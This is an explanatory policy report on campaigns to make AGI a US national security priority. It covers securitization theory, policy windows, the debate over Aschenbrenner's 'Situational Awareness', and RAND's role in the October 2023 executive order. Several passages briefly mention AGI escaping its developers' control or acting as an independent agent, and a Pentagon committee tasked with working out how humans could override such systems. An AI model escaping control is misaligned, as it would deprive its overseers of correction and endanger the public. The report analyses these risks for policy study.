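# Persuading governments to treat AGI as a national security priority, and whether doing so helps or harms

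## What treating AGI as a national security priority means

A government treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a national security priority when its leaders and security agencies devote time, staff, money and legal powers (together, "security attention") to AGI because they see it as a security matter. Security agencies are those responsible for defense, intelligence and protection against foreign threats. For about a decade, researchers, think tanks and AI companies have tried to win security attention for AGI, above all in the United States, where the government largely began to give it in 2026.

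AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) requires parity with humans in all cognitive areas, while The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires only expert-level work on a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. Some people expect it soon after AGI because they think an AGI could speed up its own improvement by rewriting its algorithms.

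A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model without paying to train it. Partly for this reason, Congress has told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, the legal publication Lawfare reports.

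Official US usage has recently departed from these meanings. An order President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" (Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text). A federal document on Super Intelligence may therefore be about a simple image-sorting program. Below, "superintelligence" has its older, narrower sense.

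The definitions matter because a government can be alarmed by AI without holding any view on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may arrive before a system counts as AGI under any definition. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses one such ability without using the term AGI. Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of frontier models' cyber abilities to decide which ones the government should look at first.

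### How the US government sets security priorities

The US government has no single list of national security priorities. A president can announce one, but issues more often rise through the National Security Council (NSC), which has advised presidents since 1947. *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the levels. Officials at the rank of assistant secretary first study an issue in a policy coordination committee. It then goes to the departments' deputy heads, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president, who decides. The council runs no operations of its own, and federal law caps its policy staff at 200, so an issue can easily stay off the agenda if nobody on the staff or in a department pushes it.

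US intelligence agencies work from a secret list of priorities, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), the president states priorities and the director of national intelligence turns them into the framework. Agencies use it to decide what to collect and where to put resources. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes it as perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence. Outsiders cannot look up where AGI stands in the framework, so they have to rely on public documents such as the agencies' annual threat assessment. The March 2026 assessment called AI a "defining technology", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

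The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) writes its own strategies, and its programs compete hard for money and its leaders' attention. Congress controls the money. It can also create an office by law, order a report or summon officials to a hearing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and National Security* (2024) describes each of these tools. Congress can pass resolutions too, but the executive branch is free to ignore them. Congress usually acts on AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passes every year. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026.

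### A ladder of priority

An official who calls AGI "a priority" may have attended one talk on it or may be running a laboratory. The ladder below separates such cases. It is this report's own framework, and no government grades itself by it. Each rung is paired with something an outsider can observe.

1. Officials hear briefings. There is testimony, a published assessment, or a war game with officials in the room.
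2. A body or a strategy takes on the issue. There is a named committee or document with a written task and a deadline.
3. Money and staff follow. A budget has a line for the work, and people fill the posts.
4. The government uses exceptional legal powers. An order on security grounds binds a company in a way that ordinary regulation would not.
5. The state directs development. Officials decide which systems to train and who may use them, and company executives do not.

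Briefings are easy to hold and there have been many, but attending one doesn't commit anyone to anything. For example, RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, has run hundreds of simulations of AI-driven crises for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

A government can create a body to work on AGI without giving it a budget. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and the text of the law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names AGI. The committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, work out how humans could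 override such systems, and report by January 31, 2027. On paper this is a strong second rung. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law provides no dedicated staff or money and requires only one meeting a quarter. They add that by June 30, 2026 nothing public showed whether the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it.

An older Pentagon office shows what a second rung without a third looks like after a few years. In 2022 the department put its Responsible AI Division in charge of overseeing careful use of AI. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete that April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department was interested mainly in adopting AI. It reported 378 separate uses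 of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by GAO, which audits for Congress.

The clearest US example of the fourth rung is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced AI models, which it later lifted (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). The early model access program in that month's executive order does not count, because companies join it voluntarily and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

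The United States has not publicly reached the fifth rung, where the government centralizes AGI development under its own control. Hastings-Woodhouse works through this as a scenario. The nearest real program is the Genesis Mission, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform under the Department of Energy. Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), is to speed up scientific discovery, so it is a state AI project but not an AGI project.

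By December 2026, the United States had reached the first two rungs and had used the fourth. On the third, it had put money and staff into AI in general but, as far as public documents show, little into AGI specifically. It had not reached the fifth, because private companies still decided what to build.

A government can skip a rung, as the US did. The ladder also measures only how much a government does, not why, and two governments on the same rung can be doing opposite things.

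### Three beliefs: tool, asset, hazard

People can use "AI is a national security issue" to express at least three different beliefs, and those who agree with the statement often do not notice that their beliefs differ.

The tool belief is that AI is useful to armed forces and spies, and it requires no view about AGI. The Pentagon's Maven system, which picks out objects in imagery and video, is a tool in this sense. So are most of the department's 378 uses of AI, judging by GAO's examples. In the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which includes the line "speed wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment (how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it).

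The asset belief is that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the established term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to hold indefinitely. The best-known advocate, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that if AI progress turns explosive, a lead of mere months could decide the outcome, even against a nuclear-armed state. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October 2026 to head a task force on AI, gave a milder version when he told a reporter that "the risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

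The hazard belief is that AGI is itself dangerous, including to the state that builds it. A system might escape its developers' control or teach an amateur to make a weapon, whichever country built it.

Many people hold all three views. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND's March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, lists two asset concerns, a sudden wonder weapon and a shift in the balance of power. It also lists two hazards, a "malicious mentor" for would-be attackers and an AGI that acts as an independent agent. The last problem, instability as states and companies race for dominance, fits none of the three categories well. It comes from other people seeing AGI as an asset, and much of the dispute over security attention is about this danger.

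A hypothetical example shows how much the beliefs differ in practice. Three governments each hold a different one, and advisers tell each government that a company in its own country may build AGI within three years.

| Sole belief | Funds | Classifies | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Drones, targeting, office software for soldiers | How its forces use AI in operations | Suppliers' limits on military use; enemy-made AI in its own networks |
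| Asset | Chips, power plants, the largest possible training runs | Model weights, training methods, progress toward AGI | Sales of chips and models to rivals |
| Hazard | Tests for dangerous abilities, research on control, ways to check what others are building | Weapon recipes and ways around safeguards | Training or release of systems past a danger threshold, at home too |

A government that sees AGI as a tool hardly reacts to its advisers. It thinks of AGI as a better product, which it will buy once it exists. It gets angry when a supplier sets conditions. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a similar case from February 2026, when Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". That is a fourth-rung measure, and it arose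 from a dispute over how a tool could be used.

The asset government treats the news as the start of a race and believes any delay at home helps its rival. It still cares about safety, since an AGI that nobody can steer is of little use to it. But if its scientists found a reliable way to control AGI, it would have good reason to keep the method secret, because the method would also help the rival field a working AGI. The hazard government would want the rival to have the method within days. It would also be willing to stop its own company, but this would achieve little unless it could find out whether others had stopped too.

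A government that sees AGI as an asset and one that sees it as a hazard would both guard model weights against theft, the first to keep its lead and the second to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. So the NSA's work on theft and sabotage is weak evidence about what US officials believe. How a government treats its own leading company while that company is ahead is better evidence, because it would help the company go faster if it saw AGI as an asset and limit the company if it saw AGI as a hazard.

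### Nationalization and product regulation

Nationalization is about who owns or controls the companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses the word broadly, to cover equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That has some merit as a description of a trend, but it puts ownership and security powers under one name, and a government can easily have one without the other. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% stakes in the big AI companies so that the public shares in the profits, and Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, as Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?*. A government could take such stakes for purely economic reasons. Conversely, the June export controls bound Anthropic without the state owning a share of it.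 Ownership and security powers overlap only near the top of the ladder, and even there a state might direct the work by contract without taking shares.

Ordinary product regulation differs from national security treatment in its purpose and its openness. A regulator publishes rules for everyone who sells a product, to protect customers and bystanders, and companies can contest the rules in court. The California and New York laws that make frontier developers report on their models are closer to this pattern. Under security treatment, the government acts because of foreign threats or risks to public safety on a national scale, security agencies make much of the assessment, and some of the evidence is secret.

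The line between national security and ordinary regulation is blurry. Either a consumer regulator or the NSA could be responsible for testing whether a model can break into a power grid. The phrase "national security" doesn't settle the question, because officials use it for everything from armies to public health and supply chains, and the Congressional Research Service declines to favor one usage. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts AGI as a commercial product with AGI as a lever of state power. It argues that the category depends partly on how policymakers frame the issue, a process that scholars call securitization.

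### The two questions

In debates about AI policy, the "sign" of an action is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). A campaign can succeed and still have a negative sign. Suppose an analyst spends years warning a defense minister that AGI is a hazard, and the minister concludes that the country must be first to build anything so powerful. The analyst has won the minister's attention, and the government climbs two rungs in a year, but it is acting on the belief that AGI is an asset.

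This report asks whether people outside government can persuade it to treat AGI as a national security priority, and whether treating it that way makes AGI safer or more dangerous. Evidence on one question does not settle the other.

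## How an issue becomes a security matter

Two theories from political science help explain how outsiders get a government to treat something as a security matter. Securitization theory describes how people come to accept an issue as an urgent threat that justifies exceptional measures. John Kingdon's account of policy windows explains why a government that has ignored a problem for years suddenly acts on it.

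### Securitization theory

In a 1989 working paper, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver sketched the idea that a head of state who calls something a security threat is claiming a right to use whatever means it takes to stop it, even though the statement sounds like a description. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences do something instead of describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, is how a person makes a promise. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

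*Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, treats Barack Obama's speech on Ebola of September 16, 2014, as a clear case of how an issue becomes a security matter. First, a speaker with authority presents something as a threat to the survival of something worth protecting. Obama presented the epidemic in West Africa as a threat to regional security, and then to global security. He also mentioned that two months earlier he had told his team to make Ebola "a national security priority". Next, an audience has to accept the claim, in this case Congress and the American public. If it does, the speaker can take exceptional measures that would otherwise be hard to justify. Obama sent a general to run a military command center in Liberia.

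Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has only made an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move. Buzan and his colleagues generally hoped such attempts would fail, because they thought emergencies cut political argument short and preferred to return issues to ordinary bargaining.

The audience is the vaguest part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2015) argues that the 1998 book gives no usable test of whether an audience has accepted a security claim. Some researchers treat a change in policy as evidence of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and acceptance inferred from a policy change can't then be used to explain that change. The outcome also depends on which audience accepts the claim. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament and the invasion went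 ahead. Balzacq and colleagues call the people who can empower the speaker the "enabling audience". For AGI in the United States this audience may be very small, since a president and a few officials can impose export controls without persuading anyone else.

The main objection to the theory is that talk matters less than material facts and bureaucratic routine. A government will take an interest in software that can break into power grids whether or not anyone gives a speech about it. The French scholar Didier Bigo and others argue that police, border guards and intelligence officers turned migration into a security issue through their daily work. They built databases and shared files, often under ordinary laws, without any dramatic declaration for an audience to accept. If this is right, a decade of essays and briefings on AGI may have mattered much less than what the models could do and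 which agency already had a budget for cyber defense.

Defenders of the theory reply that facts alone don't determine what counts as an emergency. Road crashes killed about 42,000 people in the United States in 2001, roughly 14 times as many as the September 11 attacks, but only the attacks led to a war and a new federal department. Facts limit which claims sound plausible, but people still choose among the plausible ones. Many later scholars have accepted much of the point about routine and now study speech and practice together.

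The reply refutes the view that facts alone determine what becomes a security matter, but it does not show that speech usually has much influence. Existing research cannot easily show this either because, as Balzacq and colleagues note, scholars have mostly studied attempts that succeeded. The theory also explains little about what happens once an issue is on the security agenda. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, uses the theory to explain how AI reached that agenda, but needs a separate account of institutions to explain why the three then acted so differently.

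### Policy windows

Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people working on health and transportation policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, usually because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals for years, most of which are abandoned. The political stream consists of elections, changes of staff and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens, usually briefly, when a recognized problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. People he called policy entrepreneurs write their proposals in advance and wait for a window. Some windows open on a schedule, as with the annual defense bill.

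Securitization theory implies that persuasion works when a credible speaker describes a threat to survival and the right audience accepts it, and that drastic measures follow. On Kingdon's account, the same speech will fail in most years. When it does succeed, the government adopts whatever workable proposal is already available, which may be much smaller or stranger than the speech would suggest.

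According to Balzacq and colleagues, Léonard and Kaunert's chapter *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* uses Kingdon's streams to separate the audiences a speaker faces and trace how each affects the resulting policy.

### AIDS in 2000 and climate change in 2007

On January 10, 2000, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, the AIDS epidemic in Africa. Vice President Al Gore chaired the meeting because the United States held the Council's rotating presidency that month. That spring the Clinton administration formally called AIDS a threat to US national security. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, which warned that the epidemic could endanger stability.

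A securitization theorist would count this as a success up to that point, because a powerful speaker had made a grave claim and the audience had agreed. But the resolution's measures were modest. It dealt mostly with peacekeepers, and asked for training and voluntary testing. The large sums came later, with a new Global Fund in 2002 and President George W. Bush's 2003 plan to spend $15 billion over five years. Kingdon's account fits this delay better. In 2000 AIDS drugs cost over $10,000 per patient per year, so mass treatment in Africa was hardly a workable proposal. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer, Cipla, offered them for about $350. When Bush announced his plan, he presented it mainly as an act of mercy. The security warnings may still have made the later spending more likely, but there is no way to know what would have happened without them.

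The attention also had drawbacks. Baele and Thomson cite Stefan Elbe, who argued that treating AIDS as a security threat encouraged national responses over international cooperation, and moved the response from civil society toward armies and intelligence agencies.

In April 2007, 11 retired US generals and admirals published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* through CNA, a research organization that works largely for the Navy. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it would make unstable regions worse. Congress's defense bill for fiscal year 2008 then required the Pentagon to consider how climate change would affect its facilities, capabilities and missions, and the department did so in its 2010 strategy review. A national cap on emissions, a much larger measure, passed the House in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate.

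Securitization theorists can reply that a "threat multiplier" isn't a threat to survival, so the officers never really made a securitizing move. This is fair, but the theory then predicts little about a campaign that did change what the Pentagon had to plan for. Kingdon's account explains the outcome better. The officers' proposal was cheap and could go into a bill that passes every year. The emissions cap had to get through the Senate during a weak economy, and there was too little political will to pass it.

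In both cases the security institutions mainly took up the part of the problem that looked like their existing work. The Security Council focused on infected peacekeepers, and the Pentagon focused on bases and missions. Two cases can't establish a rule, but this is what people who stress bureaucratic routine would expect. A defense ministry warned about AGI would probably start with stolen model weights and enemy cyberattacks, and be much slower to address the problem of controlling AI systems built at home.

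### Why states fail to protect humanity

Most securitization aims to protect a nation. Scholars call it macrosecuritization when the aim is to protect humanity, and the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his 2023 dissertation on why macrosecuritization so often fails. The dissertation's abstract, in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three case studies: attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

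Sears starts from the fact that there is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide between them whether one exists. Their leaders can accept either of two competing accounts. The first is that the technology endangers everyone and states must restrain themselves together, and the second is that a rival endangers the nation, which must stay ahead. Macrosecuritization, or treating the technology as a threat to all humanity, fails when leaders fear the rival more than the technology. Sears names three things that influence which account leaders accept: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government and what they want, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat.

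*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, stresses that people disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the weapons were new. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that they called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, institutions had formed around the bomb, and removing it had become very difficult.

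It is hard to draw lessons about rhetoric from this record, because intense rivalry makes leaders talk about the nation and also makes cooperation fail. The talk could be more a symptom of rivalry than a cause of the failure. Sears includes the balance of power among his variables, so he doesn't claim that rhetoric alone explains the outcomes, but some people who use his findings write as though it does.

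Security policy that aims to protect "humanity" may also do harm. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to an earlier paper by Sears that proposed making humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They argue that somebody has to define humanity's interests and choose the emergency measures, and that this will probably be a powerful state or a global security elite. Treating humanity's survival as a security matter could also carry over habits from national security, such as secrecy and dividing the world into friends and enemies.

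In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 US texts from government, technical organizations and the press. The technical organizations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity. Government texts used both a language of threats, which stresses adversaries and urgent action, and a language of risks, which stresses monitoring and regulation. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer that language because it allows steadier and more cooperative policy. Their coding shows how people wrote about AI, but not which texts changed a decision.

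### The critique of "Situational Awareness"

In 2024 a critic turned Sears's work against Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series, which had presented superintelligence as a matter of US national security. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An issue becomes a security matter because people with influence persuade others to treat it as one. To call a national AGI race inevitable therefore helps to start it.
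2. When the national story has beaten the humanity story in the past, states have dealt badly with threats to everyone.
3. Aschenbrenner tells the national story. The series mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and the enemy in it is mostly China.
4. Expert communities can affect which story wins, as they did with the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and the AI safety community has more money and focus than most of its predecessors had.

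The critic concluded that the series makes a dangerous outcome more likely and rules out better ones, such as a moratorium or a single international project. The critic also expected that a government that came to see supremacy as necessary for its survival would keep racing even with a comfortable lead.

One reader objected that the second premise was circular. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a failure to deal with the threat, so calling such failure dangerous "by definition" proves nothing. The critic who had made the argument accepted that the wording was poor and said the real question was whether national framing causes the failure. Another reader doubted the first premise because military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric.

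Others asked what the alternative was. They thought that if neither a pause nor a shared human effort was likely, security officials might be the only people able to persuade a Republican administration to act on AI safety. The critic answered that Republicans care about other things too, and that a bad option is still bad when the good one is unlikely. One reader traced the disagreement to beliefs about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it in a matter of months if the United States had a big enough lead, which would make a lead very valuable. Someone who thinks the problem is much harder will see the race as mostly dangerous.

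The critique shows that Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because he hardly considers treating AGI as a common threat. It doesn't show that the common-threat argument would have prevailed if he had made it. The word counts are good evidence of what he emphasized, but they don't show whether he influenced anyone in government.

### Leicht on the self-fulfilling prophecy

In March 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht made a related argument about the whole field in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He was responding to people who increasingly treated a security takeover of AI as settled and debated only how to do it well.

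Leicht uses "securitization" for a spectrum of how much control the security establishment has over a technology. The Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers are at the high end, energy production is somewhere in the middle, and computers and the internet are near the low end. AI moves toward the high end whenever the security establishment takes over decisions about its development or use from civilian and commercial hands. Buzan and his colleagues instead used the term to describe what an audience believes.

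Leicht thought several barriers stood in the way of a government takeover of AI. Companies could work toward advanced AI by building products that people would pay for, so they needed no push from the state. Private investors were covering the cost, and competition among US companies was keeping them ahead of foreign rivals. Near-term models also seemed less useful to armies than to businesses, since military work demands much higher reliability. The political barriers were cost and ideology. Taking charge of AI would be very expensive, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted government to leave the industry alone. Leicht pointed out that Trump talked almost entirely about civilian matters when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion data-center plan for OpenAI. Leicht still thought a takeover was possible, and that an outside shock could remove these barriers.

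So why did so many people predict one? Leicht's answer is that many of them would gain from it:

- Leading AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out newer competitors.
- Companies selling AI to the military could win contracts that last for years.
- Safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product.

He added that some people may say "the government will step in" simply to mean that AI will be a very big deal. Once enough prominent people make the prediction, others rewrite their proposals to fit it and attract money and staff, which brings government intervention closer.

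Companies also use the security argument in a way that doesn't fit Leicht's account well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the White House when it asked for advice on its AI plan, and finds that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for example, argued that the nation's security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". A company that argues this way wants the government to see AI as vital to the nation but not to interfere in the company's business.

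In 2026 the political barriers proved weaker than the commercial ones, since the same administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models while private companies kept deciding what to build. This doesn't prove that the predictions were self-fulfilling, because events would look much the same if more capable models had produced both the predictions and the government's reaction. Leicht allowed that he might be wrong and that AI might matter more to security, and sooner, than he thought.

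## How to tell whether analysts influenced a policy

An adviser's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the adviser. Suppose an analyst recommends a rule in March and the government adopts it in October. If the government would have adopted the same rule then anyway, the analyst had no counterfactual influence, however closely the rule follows the recommendation. If the government would otherwise have adopted the rule two years later, the analyst brought it forward by two years.

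Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a particular adviser, and several advisers often give the same advice at once. On September 19, 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on advanced technology and national security, from RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). If three witnesses ask for similar rules, the policy may be the same without any one of them.

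Officials also tend to consult people they already agree with. A minister who wants export controls will invite an analyst who favors them, and it will look to outsiders as if the analyst persuaded the minister. Most people who tell the story also have a reason to exaggerate the analyst's influence. Think tanks need results to show their donors, while opponents of a policy may prefer blaming a hidden network to admitting that elected leaders wanted it.

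Political scientists who study think tanks have faced the same problems. Donald Abelson, in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), counted newspaper mentions and appearances before Congress, but warned that these measure visibility rather than influence. Andrew Rich, in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), argued that research has the best chance of changing a policy early, before politicians have taken sides, and that later they mostly use it to support positions they already hold. By Rich's account, analysts should have had a good chance of influencing AI policy around 2020, since few politicians had a position on it yet.

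### What security officials read and use

Avey and Desch (2013), in *2011 Policymaker Survey*, got answers from 234 senior US security officials, about a quarter of those they tried to reach. Nine in ten knew Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" thesis, that civilizations will matter more than states in world politics. Of those who knew it, 69% called it very or somewhat useful to policymakers, but only 37% were very or somewhat confident that it was accurate. 32% said it influenced their own work. The figure was 65% for a counterinsurgency theory that puts protecting civilians first, which the US military was then trying to apply in two wars. Most officials who knew that theory had learned of it from opinion pieces or colleagues.

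A summary by Avey and Desch (2014), *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant*, reported that officials follow research but dislike jargon and elaborate technique. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) asked officials to name up to three main sources of information about international affairs. Internet news was the most common answer, at 48%, while 36% named professional networks and 20% named academic books and articles. About 29% had held a post at a think tank or foundation. Only about 8% of the people contacted replied, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

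These surveys probably miss some influence because they cover senior people, while research often enters government through junior staff, as Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out. If an aide reads a RAND report and writes a memo drawing on it, an official who acts on the memo could honestly answer that RAND had no effect.

Officials may rely on outsiders more for AI than for older subjects. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 security practitioners and policymakers in 2026. Some of them complain in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the government depends on industry for expertise and can't evaluate AI on its own.

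### How advice reaches officials

Published analysis is the easiest channel to trace because it is public and has a date, but publication doesn't show that anyone in government read it. Testimony at least puts the analyst in front of officials. After hearing RAND's Jeff Alstott and others in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

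Analysts can also supply draft text, and outsiders who see the draft can compare it with the final policy. Private briefings leave the fewest traces. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several people in a philanthropic network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that this was because the plan wasn't final. Congress never passed such a licensing law, despite Alstott's access and detailed plan.

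Some outside groups pay for staff who work inside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Similarly, the nonprofit TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in Congress through fellowships. A lent staffer can explain a technology and help write a bill, but works for someone else. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), one former TechCongress fellow said that rank, committee and seniority matter more in Congress than good ideas.

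A government may also hire the analyst. Jason Matheny has moved between government and policy research several times. He ran the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as he told senators in Matheny (2023), *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He was also the founding director of CSET, then worked in the Biden White House, and now heads RAND. Analysts who join the government gain authority, which makes it more likely that they influenced policy themselves but harder to separate their former employer's influence from their own.

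### Four tests

Four tests help to judge a claim of influence:

1. Timing: did the advice reach officials before they settled on the policy? The date that matters is when they decided, which may be months before the announcement.
2. Match of text: does the policy follow the advice in its details? A shared odd number or phrase is better evidence than a shared topic.
3. Access: could the adviser reach the people who decided or wrote the policy?
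4. Rival explanations: would events, other advisers or the officials' own views have produced the same policy?

Timing is what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a hoop test. Failing it rules out a claim of influence, but passing it does little to confirm one. A claim can pass the first three tests even if the adviser made no difference, so the fourth is usually decisive.

A verdict therefore needs separate grades for the evidence that the adviser's work entered the policy and the evidence that the policy would have been different without it. In the verdicts below, each grade is weak, moderate or strong.

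### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI. Section 4, on safety and security, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs, security and safety test results.

That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a September 2024 letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses "informed" the coming order, according to the Washington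 Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND and its critics therefore agree that it contributed to the order but disagree about how much.

Alstott's testimony can't have started work on the order. He testified only six weeks before the signing, and the White House had said in July that it was already writing an order. The timing therefore supports Cruz's case less than it seems to. The testimony is better read as a public record of what RAND had been recommending in private since at least the spring.

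Cruz's claim about the text is partly right. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) contains the recommendations, and the order has weaker counterparts to most of them.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Large computing clusters must be reported and secure, and their operators must know who is using them for big training runs | Owners had to report clusters; the Commerce Department was to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers training large models |
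| Mandatory security for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations had to report their security measures |
| Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Developers had to report their own test results; nobody gained the power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbor where companies and government share safety problems | No clear counterpart |
| Customer checks by sellers of synthetic DNA | A screening standard, binding on buyers with federal research money |
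| Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | The same standard |

The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the most specific match. But Markus Anderljung and colleagues had used that number as an example in their July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the White House could have found it elsewhere.

RAND clearly had access, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before joining RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added records of how Matheny, while in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. These records show how closely the people knew each other, but they don't prove the earlier story about RAND, because they concern a hiring that took place before Matheny went to RAND and don't show who drafted Section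 4.

There are good explanations for the order other than analysts' influence. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and in 2023 the administration got more than a dozen companies to promise safety testing, information sharing and investment in security, as Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) recounts. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center on biological and emerging threats, told VentureBeat that these promises already covered the protection of model weights. He said his own center had no direct part in the order, and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do".

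There is strong evidence that RAND's work entered Section 4 of the order. There is moderate evidence that the reporting rules would have looked different without RAND, since it supplied text but others were circulating similar ideas. There is weak evidence that there would have been no order without RAND, and it is hard to find anyone at the White House who has suggested this.

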